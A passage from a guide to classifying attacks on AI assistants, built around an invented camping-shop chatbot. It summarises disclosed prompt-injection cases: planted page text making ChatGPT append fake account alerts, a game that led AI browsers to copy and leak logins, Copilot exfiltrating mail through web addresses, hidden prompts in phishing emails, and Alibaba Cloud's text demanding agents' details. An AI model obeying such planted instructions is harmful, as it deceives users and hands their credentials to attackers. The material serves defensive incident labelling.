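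Some evidence also suggests that persuasion and injection exploit different weaknesses. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market where AI agents bought from businesses, some of which put fake endorsements, false signs of popularity or injected instructions in their descriptions. Frontier models mostly resisted manipulation, while two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-2507, paid more to businesses that used fake authority or popularity. The paper also cautions that resistance to these psychological tactics doesn't guarantee resistance to injected instructions. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) treats Cialdini's principles and methods such as overriding instructions as separate dimensions of an attack.

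Social engineering should be a separate class if people deceive the assistant without overriding its instructions and the shop would respond to those cases differently. The shop can check for such cases by counting how often the social engineering label appears without the prompt injection label. They will probably be common if the assistant can issue refunds. If it only compares tents, there may be hardly any, and a note in the technique field would then be enough and leave less room for disagreement.

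### When the assistant deceives its user

Deception of users gives another reason to keep the label, because the person deceived may have done nothing except ask for a summary. In May 2026 the security company Permiso disclosed an attack of this kind on ChatGPT. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* describes how it works:

1. The attacker adds a short instruction to a web page, such as the description of a software project.
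2. A user opens the page and asks ChatGPT to summarise it. The researchers did this through a menu in the Firefox browser, though they say the fault does not lie with Firefox.
3. The instruction tells ChatGPT to follow its normal summary with a second section about the user's account.
4. ChatGPT writes an accurate summary and then reports that someone has added a new device to the account, with a link to click.

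The link was live, and nothing in the reply showed that it came from the web page. Permiso argues that this is the larger problem, because users extend their trust in ChatGPT to whatever appears in its replies. In another version, the reply displayed a QR code for the user to scan with a phone, which avoids many desktop protections, such as being able to see a link's destination before clicking. The attack also worked on an ordinary web page that the researchers had made.

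Permiso showed that the attack was possible but did not report a success rate or test whether real users would believe the alert. It first reported the problem to OpenAI on 29 April. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce the attack, and a revised report was marked as a duplicate of an earlier one. In *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures*, eWeek inferred from this timeline that OpenAI had not yet fixed the problem.

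The attacker controlled ChatGPT's reply with a blunt instruction about its format, without having to persuade the assistant, and aimed the false story at the user. In the restructuring email, the story was aimed at the assistant, and the user saw no sign of the theft. Both attacks count as prompt injection and social engineering, even though they deceive different targets. If the link in the fake alert asks for a password, that attack is also credential fishing.

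The researchers also used an image to record when someone read the summary and from what network address. Such an image does not deceive anyone, so if an attacker planted it without a false alert, the label would be prompt injection alone.

To recognise this form, a labeller has to compare the assistant's reply with the material it fetched, because the user's message is usually harmless. The clearest sign is a claim about something the assistant had no access to. An assistant summarising a web page normally has no access to the list of devices on the user's account, so a warning about a new device is suspicious even if it is well written. If the fetched page contains the same warning, the labeller has found its source.

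The wording of the reply can also help. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines several manipulative cues aimed at people, including false urgency, appeals to guilt, and promises of rewards the speaker cannot deliver. These cues show that a reply is manipulative but not who is responsible. If the camping assistant invents a tent shortage to close a sale, and nothing it read contained an instruction to do so, the assistant has behaved badly but there is no attacker. If the shop's system prompt instructed it to invent shortages, the customer has a complaint against the shop, but nobody has attacked the assistant.

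Assistants also pass on false claims when no one has subverted them. Suppose a tent maker's page says an offer ends tonight when it actually runs all year. If the assistant attributes the claim to the tent maker, it has summarised the page correctly, and the customer is no worse off than someone who read the page. But if hidden text on the page gets the assistant to present the deadline as the camping shop's own warning, the tent maker is using the customer's trust in the shop, and the labeller should record both prompt injection and social engineering.

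## Recognising credential fishing

An attack counts as credential fishing if the attacker is trying to get a credential, whether the wording is a blunt demand, a polite support question or a puzzle. The labeller therefore has to know what counts as a credential, where the assistant could have found one and who would have received it.

### What counts as a credential

The specification for the Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools, describes credentials as secrets that grant access or authorise transactions. Four common kinds are:

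- a password, which a person types in to prove who they are
- an API key, a long string that a program sends with its requests so that a service knows whose account is asking
- a session token, which a website gives a browser after sign-in so that the user doesn't have to sign in again on every page
- a one-time code, which a service sends by text or email to confirm a sign-in, and which usually expires within minutes

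*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people install to give an agent new abilities. It lists nine types of credential, including database logins, the private keys that administrators use to reach servers, and recovery phrases for cryptocurrency wallets.

Payment details are a less obvious case. The Model Context Protocol and the similar Agent Client Protocol both treat them as credentials, but the five-label definition mentions only passwords, keys, tokens and login codes. It makes sense to include card numbers because a thief can use one immediately and the bank can cancel it.

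Some links also work as credentials. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) discusses a flaw in one of Microsoft's agents that could leak pre-authenticated download links, which let anyone who has them download a file without signing in. Similarly, a password reset link may let its holder take over an account. An ordinary link to a page that asks for a password is not a credential, because its holder still needs the password.

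### Where an assistant meets credentials

| Place | How a credential gets there |
|---|---|
| The conversation | A user pastes in a key while asking for help with some code |
| Memory | The assistant saves a detail from an earlier conversation |
| Files | Someone writes a password in a setup guide that the assistant can search |
| Configuration | A developer puts a key in the system prompt or a settings file so that the agent can use a tool |
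| Mail | Services send codes and reset links, and colleagues send each other passwords |
| A signed-in browser | The agent can open any account that the user is signed in to |

A key that a user pastes into a chat can also end up in the conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026).

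A model may be able to read a key that nobody meant to show it. Chen and colleagues found 1,371 security problems in carelessly written skills, and 1,007 of them exposed sensitive values in output, mostly through debugging lines that developers had left in. Agent software passes printed output to the model, so anyone who could question the agent could ask for the credentials. A labeller shouldn't assume that an assistant has no secrets just because its system prompt contains none.

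MITRE's catalogue has separate entries for several of these places. *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* covers settings files, *RAG Credential Harvesting* covers documents that an assistant searches, and *AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting* covers mail, code repositories and other sources that an agent reaches through its tools. The five-label scheme puts all three under one label, so the place is worth recording too.

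An attacker can ask the model for a credential it can read, get an agent to fetch one and send it out, or get the assistant to ask its user for one. Each method leaves different evidence.

### Asking the model for a secret it can read

When a visitor asks the camping assistant for the key to the stock database, the log may contain only her message and the reply. Her request is enough to justify the label "credential fishing" if she has no right to the key.

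Vaguer requests take longer to classify. A visitor who asks what settings the assistant uses may just be curious. If she then asks for the line containing the key, the labeller can classify the session as credential fishing.

Often the reply triggers the alert instead, as with the credential alert in Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services*. *New innovations to protect custom AI applications with Defender for Cloud* (Shiran_H, 2025) describes one of these alerts for a fictional outdoor shop's chatbot. The analyst can see the user's prompt, the reply with the secret removed, the type of secret, the user's identity and network address, and the data store the secret came from. The application's name is also useful, because there is no good reason for a shop's chatbot to reveal the company's secrets.

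This evidence can show that a credential leaked, but the labeller has to read the prompt to tell whether anyone was fishing for it. Suppose a new employee asks the camping assistant how to connect to the stock system, and the assistant quotes a setup guide that contains a password. The alert is correct and the shop should replace the password, but the employee has not attacked anything.

Searching prompts for words like "password" works badly because such words often appear in ordinary instructions, such as a note that the user will need an API key. Chen and colleagues found credential keywords in the descriptions of 4,127 skills, but only 309 remained after they checked the surrounding sentences for signs of risky handling, injection or persuasion. A shop's chat logs will have the same problem, since customers often forget their passwords.

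### Making an agent fetch a secret and send it out

An agent that can read mail and open web pages can find a credential and send it out without showing it in the chat. The log then records the agent reading something from outside, opening a place where a credential is stored and contacting another server. Each step may look normal on its own.

OpenAI examines such attacks with source-sink analysis. A source is a way for the attacker to influence the system, such as a web page that the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. The attacker needs both. In the earlier example, where a hidden note asks for the camping shop's database key, the source is the tent maker's product page and the sink is sending a message to the outside address.

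OpenAI uses this analysis to design defences. A labeller can also use it after an attempted attack, by identifying the item that was meant to go from the victim to the sink. If the item is a credential and the sink would deliver it to someone with no right to it, the label is credential fishing, however the attack is worded.

Sinks, the routes by which data can leave a system, are easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that an agent may send private data inside a web address without the user noticing, for example while loading an image. ChatGPT therefore checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of the public web that OpenAI builds without access to users' conversations. If it doesn't, ChatGPT warns the user or tries another site. OpenAI notes that this only guards against leaks through the address itself, and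 that a site could still deceive the user.

The security company LayerX tested this route on five AI browsers and a browser plug-in, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude plug-in for Chrome. A web page invited each agent to play a game that rewarded wrong answers, which led the agent to treat its usual rules as suspended. All six agents then copied login credentials from an account the user was signed in to and shared them with the attacker.

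*Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the results in June and noted that the test used a harmless file. LayerX says OpenAI fixed the problem and Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the other three companies did not reply. LayerX doesn't give a success rate over repeated runs, so the test shows that the attack was possible on all six products but not how reliable it was.

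The test shows why a labeller can't classify an attack from its wording alone. According to LayerX, the instruction that led to the credentials was to open a page and copy the contents of a text box. A labeller who read only that instruction would have no reason to think of passwords. The record of the agent's steps would show that the page was in the user's work account, that the box contained a login and that the agent gave it away.

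Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another case, a flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for individuals. The security company disclosed it in August. If a victim clicked a link to the real Copilot website, Copilot ran the attacker's prompt and could search the victim's connected mail. In a test, it retrieved an email containing a password. Varonis also gives an example of Copilot sending the text of such an email to an outside server inside a web address.

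Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* lists the product as Copilot Web and records that Microsoft had fixed the flaw and knew of no exploitation. The United Nations University says the flaw did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for organisations.

This case is hard to label because Copilot treated the attacker's prompt as if the victim had typed it, so the conversation would seem to show a user searching her own mail for a password, which is normal. The suspicious part is the web request that followed, to a server she had no reason to contact. The password was encoded in the request's address, so the labeller would have to decode the address to see it.

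Microsoft 365 Copilot had a related flaw, which Microsoft has also fixed. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how an attacker could use it to steal the title of a victim's email. Titles sometimes contain login codes, so a request for a title may be an attempt to get a code. If someone triggered a code by trying to sign in to one of the victim's accounts a minute before the request, the labeller has good reason to call the theft credential fishing. Without such evidence, a request for the latest title could be an attempt to steal almost anything.

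When an attack uses planted text, the labeller can classify it as credential fishing once they know what the attacker wanted and where it was to be sent. Text that names a database key and an outside address is enough, even if the agent ignored it. When the text is vague, the labeller has to follow the agent's steps until it is clear what the attacker wanted. If the agent stopped at the first step and the attacker's page has since disappeared, there may be enough evidence for prompt injection but not for credential fishing.

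The labeller may also need to look at several steps together, because one fragment of a credential might look like a meaningless string. FINOS's *Credential harvesting via agent tools and storage*, an entry in a threat catalogue from a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes attacks in which an agent collects fragments from different places and combines them into a full credential.

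### Making the assistant ask its user

Sometimes the assistant has never seen the credential, because the user has memorised it or has it on their phone. The attacker then has to get the assistant to ask the user for it or to show them a link to a page that asks for it.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers put instructions in the title of a Google Calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, it recommended a crowdfunding project that the attacker had chosen and provided a link. The researchers note that the link could instead lead to a page that collects passwords. Like Permiso, they warn that users trust what an assistant tells them more than they would trust an email or text message.

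As with other attempts to deceive the user, the evidence of credential fishing is in the fetched material and in the reply, where the assistant asks for a credential or links to a false sign-in page. An instruction in the fetched material to ask for a password is enough to justify the label, even if the assistant ignores it. A labeller who has only the reply should trace the request to an outside source before applying the label, because the shop's own developers may have told the assistant to ask.

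Under the Model Context Protocol, a tool must not use a form inside the assistant to request passwords, keys, tokens or payment details. It must send the user to a separate web page, so that the secret doesn't pass through the assistant's software. The Agent Client Protocol has the same rule and forbids agents from falling back on a form if the separate page isn't available. A password form inside a chat is therefore suspicious, though it could come from a careless developer. A separate page isn't necessarily safe either, since an attacker could have made it.

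Microsoft has separate alerts for phishing links that come from the application, from the user and from an unclear source. The source matters because a user might paste in a suspicious link to ask whether it is safe. The alert would describe this as a phishing attempt, even though the user is trying to avoid one. A link that appears in thirty conversations is much more suspicious than one that appears in a single worried question. According to Microsoft, analysts can use the recorded user and network address to connect repeated lures with related credential activity.

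### Cases near the boundary

Theft of other personal data is not credential fishing. The restructuring email in OpenAI's example was meant to obtain an employee's name and address, which don't let anyone sign in. Varonis also used the Copilot flaw to extract the email address of the person who had sent the victim's latest message. The source and sink were much the same as in the password theft, but an email address is only contact information, so the label would not apply. The Agent Client Protocol makes a similar distinction by not categorically banning forms that collect a name, email address or username.

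Ordering an assistant to reveal its private system prompt is direct prompt injection, but *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that the prompt may contain credentials. The labeller should add credential fishing only if the visitor asked for a key or the rest of the session shows that she was looking for one. The shop has to replace an exposed key whether or not the label is added.

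Signing in to the assistant with a credential stolen elsewhere is a later stage of an attack than credential fishing, because the thief already has a credential. The evidence is likely to be a change in how the account behaves, such as a new network address or different software, and Microsoft has a separate alert for such anomalies. The session still needs checking, because the thief may use the assistant to look for more credentials.

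An attacker can also misuse an agent's access without obtaining the credential behind it. Kenney and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a credential vault, tested a design in which the agent names the service it wants and separate software adds the key. In this small test of the company's own product, all 16 checks had the expected security outcome, and the agent could make an authorised request without being able to see the key. If an attacker persuades such an agent to delete the camping shop's stock records, the agent has misused a key that the attacker never asked for or received.

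People also have honest reasons to ask for their own credentials. A developer may ask a coding agent where a project keeps its API key, or a customer may ask an assistant to find the login code that has just arrived in her inbox. Both have a right to the credential, and the answer goes only to their own screen. Chen and colleagues made a similar allowance for skills that used credentials openly and needed them to work. Their runtime tests flagged 1,427 skills, of which they judged 907 to be benign.

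The labeller has to check whether the person asking for a credential owns it. A visitor who tells the camping assistant that she has lost "her" database key may be an employee or a thief, and her message could be the same in either case. The account she used and its permissions are better evidence than her explanation.

### Revoking the credential first

Credential fishing needs the fastest response of the four named classes because a stolen credential can work outside the assistant. Kenney and colleagues point out that an attacker can reuse a long-lived token away from the original agent, user and session. If the camping shop suspends the visitor's account, she can still open the stock database with a key she has already copied.

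The shop should revoke the key, so that it stops working, and issue a new one. Deleting the message or file that exposed the old key is not enough. After Chen and colleagues reported exposed credentials, developers removed them from 107 code repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies.

The right response depends on which credential was stolen. For a session token, the service should sign the user out everywhere. A one-time code may have expired before anyone reads the alert, so the analyst should look for sessions opened with it. The owner of a cryptocurrency wallet can't change its recovery phrase, so they have to move the money to a new wallet.

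The shop can revoke a key before an analyst is certain how to label the attempt, because a thief may need only minutes to use the key and the analyst can correct a wrong label the next day. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which detected unauthorised access to its users' stored secrets in 2024 and advised those affected to replace them, although its disclosure did not establish that the intruder had taken every secret. Replacing a key may stop the shop's assistant from working until someone installs the new one. If the logs show that the assistant refused and the key never left storage, the shop can keep the key and still label the attempt.

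The shop also has to remove the source of the attack. In the Copilot case, Varonis found that a web page could plant instructions in the assistant's permanent memory, including instructions to forward its later output, and that these survived password changes. The camping shop should block the planted page, clear any affected memory and cut off the agent's access before putting a new key where the old one was. Otherwise the agent may hand over the new key too.

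## Labelling attacks that fit several categories

A blended attack meets the definitions of two or more classes. The attack that used a hidden note to ask the camping shop's assistant for the stock database key combined prompt injection, social engineering and credential fishing. A labeller needs a rule for such cases, and depending on the rule, the same eight incidents can produce three cases of credential fishing or none.

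### How common blends are

Damianakis and Psounis provide the best counts, although they counted mechanisms for constructing an injection rather than the five labels. Of the 4,663 benchmark templates they labelled, 38% used only one of the six mechanisms. In their sample from the LLMail-Inject competition, 4% used only one, or 7.5% after a correction based on human labels.

These figures exaggerate how elaborate the attacks are. Nearly every template counts as "instruction manipulation" by default, so any other mechanism makes it a combination. Counting templates with three or more mechanisms is more informative, since at least two of the mechanisms must be something other than instruction manipulation. Just under a quarter of the benchmark templates and just over three quarters of the LLMail-Inject templates had three or more. None of the thirteen disclosed incidents needed more than three.

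Many of these combinations would still get only one label in the five-label scheme. For example, an attacker who puts an instruction in a fake system message and disguises it with a cipher uses three mechanisms, but all three are prompt injection. Only persuasion would add a second label, so the share of templates that contained persuasion is a better guide to how many attacks need two labels. That share was under a third for the benchmarks and more than half for LLMail-Inject.

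The true share of blended attacks in these two sets is probably higher, because PIAtlas leaves out the attacker's goal and so doesn't identify injections that were also credential fishing or scraping. There seems to be no published figure for how often the five labels overlap in ordinary traffic.

### A phishing email with two readers

Attackers can also combine an ordinary scam with an attack on an assistant. In July 2025, Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts hidden in harmless-looking emails. The security company later analysed a campaign whose emails each also carried a lure for the human reader. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a sample that looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters. Its attachment was password-protected, and the message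 included the password. If the reader overlooked the email, hidden text could get their assistant to describe it as legitimate or urgent.

This attack is prompt injection because of the hidden text, and social engineering because the attacker uses the assistant's summary to deceive the reader. Without the hidden text, it would be ordinary phishing, which is outside the five-label scheme.

Whether the message is credential fishing depends on what its attachment does. Barracuda says opening it would lead to credential theft or malware, so the labeller needs someone to open it on an isolated machine and find out which. The password in the message is not evidence either way, because the attacker supplied it and it only unlocks the attachment. Email scanners find the attachment hard to inspect while it is locked.

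Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It did give several other examples of hidden instructions, and they show how much the labels can vary within one family of attacks:

- Hidden text in an invoice told an assistant to add a fake priority task, changing the bank details for a supplier. This is prompt injection and social engineering. It is not credential fishing, because the attacker wanted to replace the payment details, not to learn them.
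- Hidden text in a job application told a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. This is prompt injection alone.
- Someone pretended that a support bot was in maintenance mode so that it would reveal its configuration. This is prompt injection and, because the maintenance was a lie, social engineering. It would also be credential fishing if the attacker was after keys in the configuration.
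- Poisoned documentation could get a coding assistant to add a line that steals credentials to a program's sign-in code. This is prompt injection. The credentials would come from people who later use the program, so a strict reading of the definition excludes credential fishing. It seems sensible to include it anyway, because the attacker gets the credentials by subverting the assistant.

When an email targets both a person and an assistant, the team that runs the mail system may record it as phishing while the team that runs the assistant records it as prompt injection. Adding the two teams' totals then counts the email as two attacks. The teams can prevent this by recording it under a shared incident number.

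### Alibaba Cloud's messages to agents

In December 2026 a developer found text aimed at AI agents in replies from a large company's own servers. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), his agent had been querying his cloud account through Alibaba's official command-line tool for about an hour when some of the queries stopped returning data. They returned a long block of English text instead, which told the agent to send back:

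- the computer's login name and the email address attached to the developer's code
- its internet address and details of any cloud machine it was running on
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and tools

The developer pointed out that his queries needed none of this. He sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent sent anything. An analyst can label the case by checking the four named labels one at a time.

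The prompt injection label applies because the text came from Alibaba in a tool result, which has no authority over the agent. The text requested a report on the developer's own computer, although he had asked about his cloud resources, and obeying it would have served Alibaba. A service can reasonably use an error message to tell a program to slow down or sign in again without this being an injection, but this message tried to get the agent to collect unrelated information without asking its user.

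Social engineering also applies, though less clearly. The text labelled the demand an "attestation", as if it were a routine identity check. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection*, the text also included a threat to refuse the agent's requests and a promise of a code that would unlock further ones. Services do turn away clients that won't identify themselves, so the threat alone could be a statement of terms, but using it to get an agent's private instructions looks more like pressure. The case would probably be indeterminate under Boots's stricter test, because Alibaba says it was trying to detect abuse.

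Credential fishing does not apply, because nothing on the list is a password, key, token or login code. A login name identifies an account but doesn't open it. The text still put credentials at some risk, because it told the agent to look for the model's name in environment variables and a settings file, where developers often keep keys. If an agent had sent the whole file, its owner should have revoked any keys in it, but the label would stay the same because it depends on what the text asked for.

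Scraping does not apply on the available evidence. The text asked one agent for one set of details, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour. If Alibaba turned out to have collected the instructions of thousands of agents this way, the label would be worth reconsidering.

The labels are therefore prompt injection and social engineering. Alibaba's motive belongs in the goal field. The company said that frequent calls from the agent had triggered a rule against abuse, that it would use the details only for security, and that it would stop sending such countermeasures in the form of prompts. In this respect the text resembles the hiking blogger's hidden line.

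The goal field should attribute this explanation to Alibaba, because it doesn't account for everything. The developer later got the same text in reply to a single request, as long as the request carried the official tool's exact identifier. He also found that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba's domain, which is good evidence that Alibaba sent the text. The two labels would be the same even if an intruder had inserted the text.

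### Four rules for recording a blend

A shop could record blended attacks in at least four ways:

- **One label by precedence.** The shop ranks the labels, and each attack gets the highest-ranked label that fits.
- **Primary plus secondary.** Each attack gets the highest-ranked label that fits and, if there is another, the next one down.
- **All that apply.** The labeller checks every label and records each one that fits.
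- **One label per axis.** The labeller answers several separate questions, such as what the attacker wanted and whether the text overrode an instruction, and gives one answer to each.

Most of the 29 earlier schemes in Damianakis and Psounis's main comparison allow an attack to have several categories in some form. Some let the labeller choose any number of categories from one list, while others require a value on each of several axes. PIAtlas uses the first method, which Damianakis and Psounis compare to the periodic table because each element has one place in the table but a molecule can combine several elements.

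Giskard's *What the Scan Looks For*, the documentation for a tool that tests AI agents, describes a labelling system with separate axes. One family of tags records the kind of harm a test checks for, another the part of the system that may be at fault, and another the form of the attack. Users can group the same results by any of these.

Choosing the questions is the hard part. If a single question about technique offers prompt injection and social engineering as alternative answers, the labeller will often need both. It works better to ask separately whether the text was meant to override an instruction and whether the attacker tried to deceive or pressure anyone. Goals can overlap too, as with the bot that harvests login codes, so a team that sees such attacks should add a question about bulk collection.

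### Eight incidents under each rule

The following incidents are invented. They count direct injection as prompt injection, and none of them needed to succeed.

- **Saved password.** The camping assistant opens a web page with a hidden line telling it to send the password saved for a supplier's website to an outside address.
- **False administrator.** A visitor says he is the shop's administrator and asks for the stock database key, which the system prompt forbids the assistant to reveal.
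- **600 accounts.** A group of 600 accounts asks ordinary questions and collects the answers to train another model, against the shop's terms.
- **Personnel story.** The shop's manager asks an agent to summarise her mail. One email claims that the personnel department needs the staff records for a review and tells the agent to forward them to an outside address.
- **False sign-in link.** Text planted in a review gets the assistant to end its summary with a warning and a link to a fake sign-in page.
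- **Document store.** A user keeps telling the assistant to drop its rules and recite the next page of the shop's internal documents, and works through the whole collection.
- **Unreadable string.** A visitor sends a string of meaningless characters, and the assistant replies normally.
- **Flood.** Someone sends thousands of enormous requests to run up the shop's bill.

The table uses two rankings for the rule that allows one label. The goal-first ranking puts credential fishing first, followed by scraping, prompt injection and social engineering. The injection-first ranking moves prompt injection to the top and leaves the others in the same order. The column for primary and secondary labels uses the goal-first ranking.

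| Incident | Goal-first | Injection-first | Primary + secondary | All that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved password | Credential fishing | Injection | Credential fishing + injection | Injection, credential fishing |
| False administrator | Credential fishing | Injection | Credential fishing + injection | Injection, social engineering, credential fishing |
| 600 accounts | Scraping | Scraping | Scraping | Scraping |
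| Personnel story | Injection | Injection | Injection + social engineering | Injection, social engineering |
| False sign-in link | Credential fishing | Injection | Credential fishing + injection | Injection, social engineering, credential fishing |
| Document store | Scraping | Injection | Scraping + injection | Injection, scraping |
| Unreadable string | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Flood | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

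The personnel story is not credential fishing, because staff records don't let anyone sign in. It isn't scraping either, because the attacker wanted one set of files, not a systematic collection. No goal label fits, so goal-first labelling falls back on the technique. The two unknowns differ because nobody can tell what the string was for, while the flood has an obvious purpose that isn't on the list.

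Adding up the columns gives these totals:

| Label | Goal-first | Injection-first | Primary + secondary | All that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Credential fishing | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Scraping | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unknown | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total labels | 8 | 8 | 13 | 15 |

A manager who saw only the goal-first totals would probably worry most about stolen credentials, while one who saw only the injection-first totals might conclude that nobody was after credentials. If the shop switched from goal-first to injection-first ranking in July, its chart would show credential fishing disappearing and injection rising fivefold, even if the attacks stayed the same.

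Social engineering gets no cases under either ranking, although it was part of three incidents. All three were also injections, and both rankings put injection higher. The label would only appear when someone deceived the assistant without overriding its instructions, like the customer who falsely claims that a tent never arrived. Readers could easily mistake the zero for an absence of social engineering. Giskard's documentation includes a similar warning about its test reports, where a threat that nobody tested looks the same as one the agent handled perfectly.

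Adding a secondary label recovers most of the missing information. It still leaves out the social engineering label for the false administrator and the false sign-in link, because each of those attacks has three labels. The shop could allow two secondary labels, but then it would be recording nearly every label anyway.

Recording every label that applies to an attack avoids discarding any. But the eight incidents here have 15 labels in total, so the percentages of incidents with each label add up to 187.5%, and a pie chart would be misleading.

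The totals also don't show which labels occurred together. In this set, all three cases of credential fishing were also injections, so better protection against injection might have helped with each of them. It would have helped less if the attackers had asked for keys directly, yet the totals could have been the same. The shop should therefore publish the combinations as well. The extra table would be short, because only four of the eleven possible combinations of two or more of the four named labels occur here.

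A rule for labelling attacks that fit several categories cannot correct for differences in how those categories are defined. OpenAI's definition of prompt injection excludes attacks by the user. If the shop adopted it, the false administrator and the document store would no longer count as prompt injection, and the total for that category would fall from five to three, even if the shop gave each attack every label that applies.

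The last rule, one label per axis, gives a record like this:

| Incident | What did the attacker want? | Did text try to override an instruction? | Whom did the attacker try to deceive or pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved password | Credentials | Yes, planted | Nobody |
| False administrator | Credentials | Yes, typed | The assistant |
| 600 accounts | Answers in bulk | No | Nobody |
| Personnel story | Staff records | Yes, planted | The assistant |
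| False sign-in link | Credentials | Yes, planted | The user |
| Document store | Documents in bulk | Yes, typed | Nobody |
| Unreadable string | Can't tell | Can't tell | Can't tell |
| Flood | To run up the bill | No | Nobody |

Each column has eight answers, so the totals for each question add up to eight. Unlike the five labels, the table distinguishes the flood from the unreadable string, and it shows that the attacker with the false link was deceiving a customer while the false administrator was deceiving the assistant. Readers can work out every label in the earlier tables from this one, but they can't work out this table from those labels.

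### When a labelling rule hides a theft

Iyer and colleagues' grid also uses one label per axis. Its cell for stealing information through planted text is empty, which shows what can go wrong when two values on an axis can both apply to the same attack. For example, an agent that emails a private file to a stranger has both been hijacked and leaked information.

The most likely cause is the rule Iyer and colleagues use to separate two of their categories. They count harmful output as bypassing safety training and harmful action as hijacking. The distinction is reasonable for those two categories, since content filtering helps with harmful text, while access controls and isolation help with harmful actions.

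They wrote the rule to decide between those two categories, but also used it to settle disagreements about information disclosure, where two human labellers had chosen different cells for 6 of 15 sampled attacks. Under the rule, sending a message or opening a web address would count as hijacking even if the purpose was theft.

Iyer and colleagues used a different procedure for benchmarks. For those that test agents, they chose the row by the attacker's goal, with unauthorised actions in one row and data theft in another. As a result, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover a cell with no attack types. The same kind of theft can count as hijacking when it comes from a paper and as extracting information when it comes from a benchmark.

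Iyer and colleagues instead blame a gap in the literature. As an example of what would belong in the cell, they give a poisoned document that tells a model to add its system prompt to its reply. The model leaks the information through text, without using a tool, so the rule would not move this kind of theft to the hijacking row.

Their comments on another empty cell also suggest that some gaps come from how the attacks were sorted. They also describe this cell, which covers disrupting a service with images, audio or video, as a gap in the literature. But they add that their papers contain such attacks and that these ended up in neighbouring cells. One example is altered videos that make a model produce over 200 times as much text.

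How they defined the attack types may also have contributed. They define most types of prompt injection by where the text arrives, such as a data source, a tool or an agent's memory. A type defined this way can cover both theft and sabotage, but it can go in only one row. The published material doesn't show how much of the problem comes from these definitions and how much from the rule.

A second language model re-sorted 200 attacks as a check, but this didn't reveal the problem. It put all 23 of the indirect injections it found in the hijacking row, so the pattern isn't specific to one model. But both models used the same categories and instructions, so they could easily give matching results that hide the thefts.

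Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks fit several cells and that choosing one loses detail. They released the full list of attacks so that other researchers can sort it again. A shop that has recorded only one label per attack can't re-sort its attacks. For example, after the eight invented incidents were labelled injection-first, nobody could tell from the labels which three were attempts to get credentials.

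### Choosing a rule

It makes sense for most teams to record every label that applies and work out a single label only when they need one. Teams with time for more detail can answer the separate questions and derive the labels from the answers.

Teams often need a single label because each alert in a queue has to go to one person first. Goal-first ranking is better here, because a possible case of credential fishing should quickly reach someone who can revoke keys, even if the attack was also an injection. That person can see the other labels and pass the planted page on to whoever blocks pages.

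There is less reason to use injection-first. An engineer who wants to know how many attacks better separation of instructions and data could have stopped can get that number equally well from the injection total under "all that apply", which also keeps credential fishing in the record.

A small team may still prefer to record one label per attack, since this is faster and leaves less to disagree about. It should then fix the ranking before labelling starts. If labellers instead choose whichever label seems most important, one may record the false administrator as social engineering because of the lie, while another records credential fishing because of the key. The team should also publish the ranking next to every chart and keep the original attacks for as long as its privacy rules allow, so that someone can relabel them.

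When teams record all the labels that fit an attack, people tend to stop after finding one. A record that lists only prompt injection could mean that the labeller checked for social engineering and found none, or never checked. Using a form where labellers mark each named label "yes", "no" or "can't tell" avoids this ambiguity. It takes a few seconds longer per attack, but makes a zero in the totals much easier to trust.

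## Deciding when to use "unknown"

"Unknown" is the right label when the evidence doesn't show what kind of attack took place. Labellers also use it for attacks they understand, because none of the other four labels fits. Of the eight invented incidents at the camping shop, both the flood of enormous requests and the string of meaningless characters were labelled "unknown", although the flood had an obvious purpose.

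### Five situations behind one label

| Situation | Example | What to record | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence | A storage fault destroyed all but three words of a blocked message | "Unknown", with a note of what is missing | Look for another copy of the log, and close the case if there isn't one |
| A new pattern | Odd lists of tent names from one account make the assistant quote wrong prices to other customers, and nobody can explain how | "Unknown", with everything the account sent | Reproduce the effect on a test copy and search for similar cases |
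| A blend | A hidden note fits three labels and the labeller can't choose | Every label that fits | Follow the shop's rule for blended attacks |
| A known attack missing from the list | Someone sends enormous requests to run up the bill | "Other", with a short name such as "flood" | Stop the attack, and count how often the name recurs |
| Doubt whether there was an attack | A visitor sends a meaningless string and the assistant replies normally | "Unknown", with the status "suspected" | Look for an innocent cause, such as faulty software |

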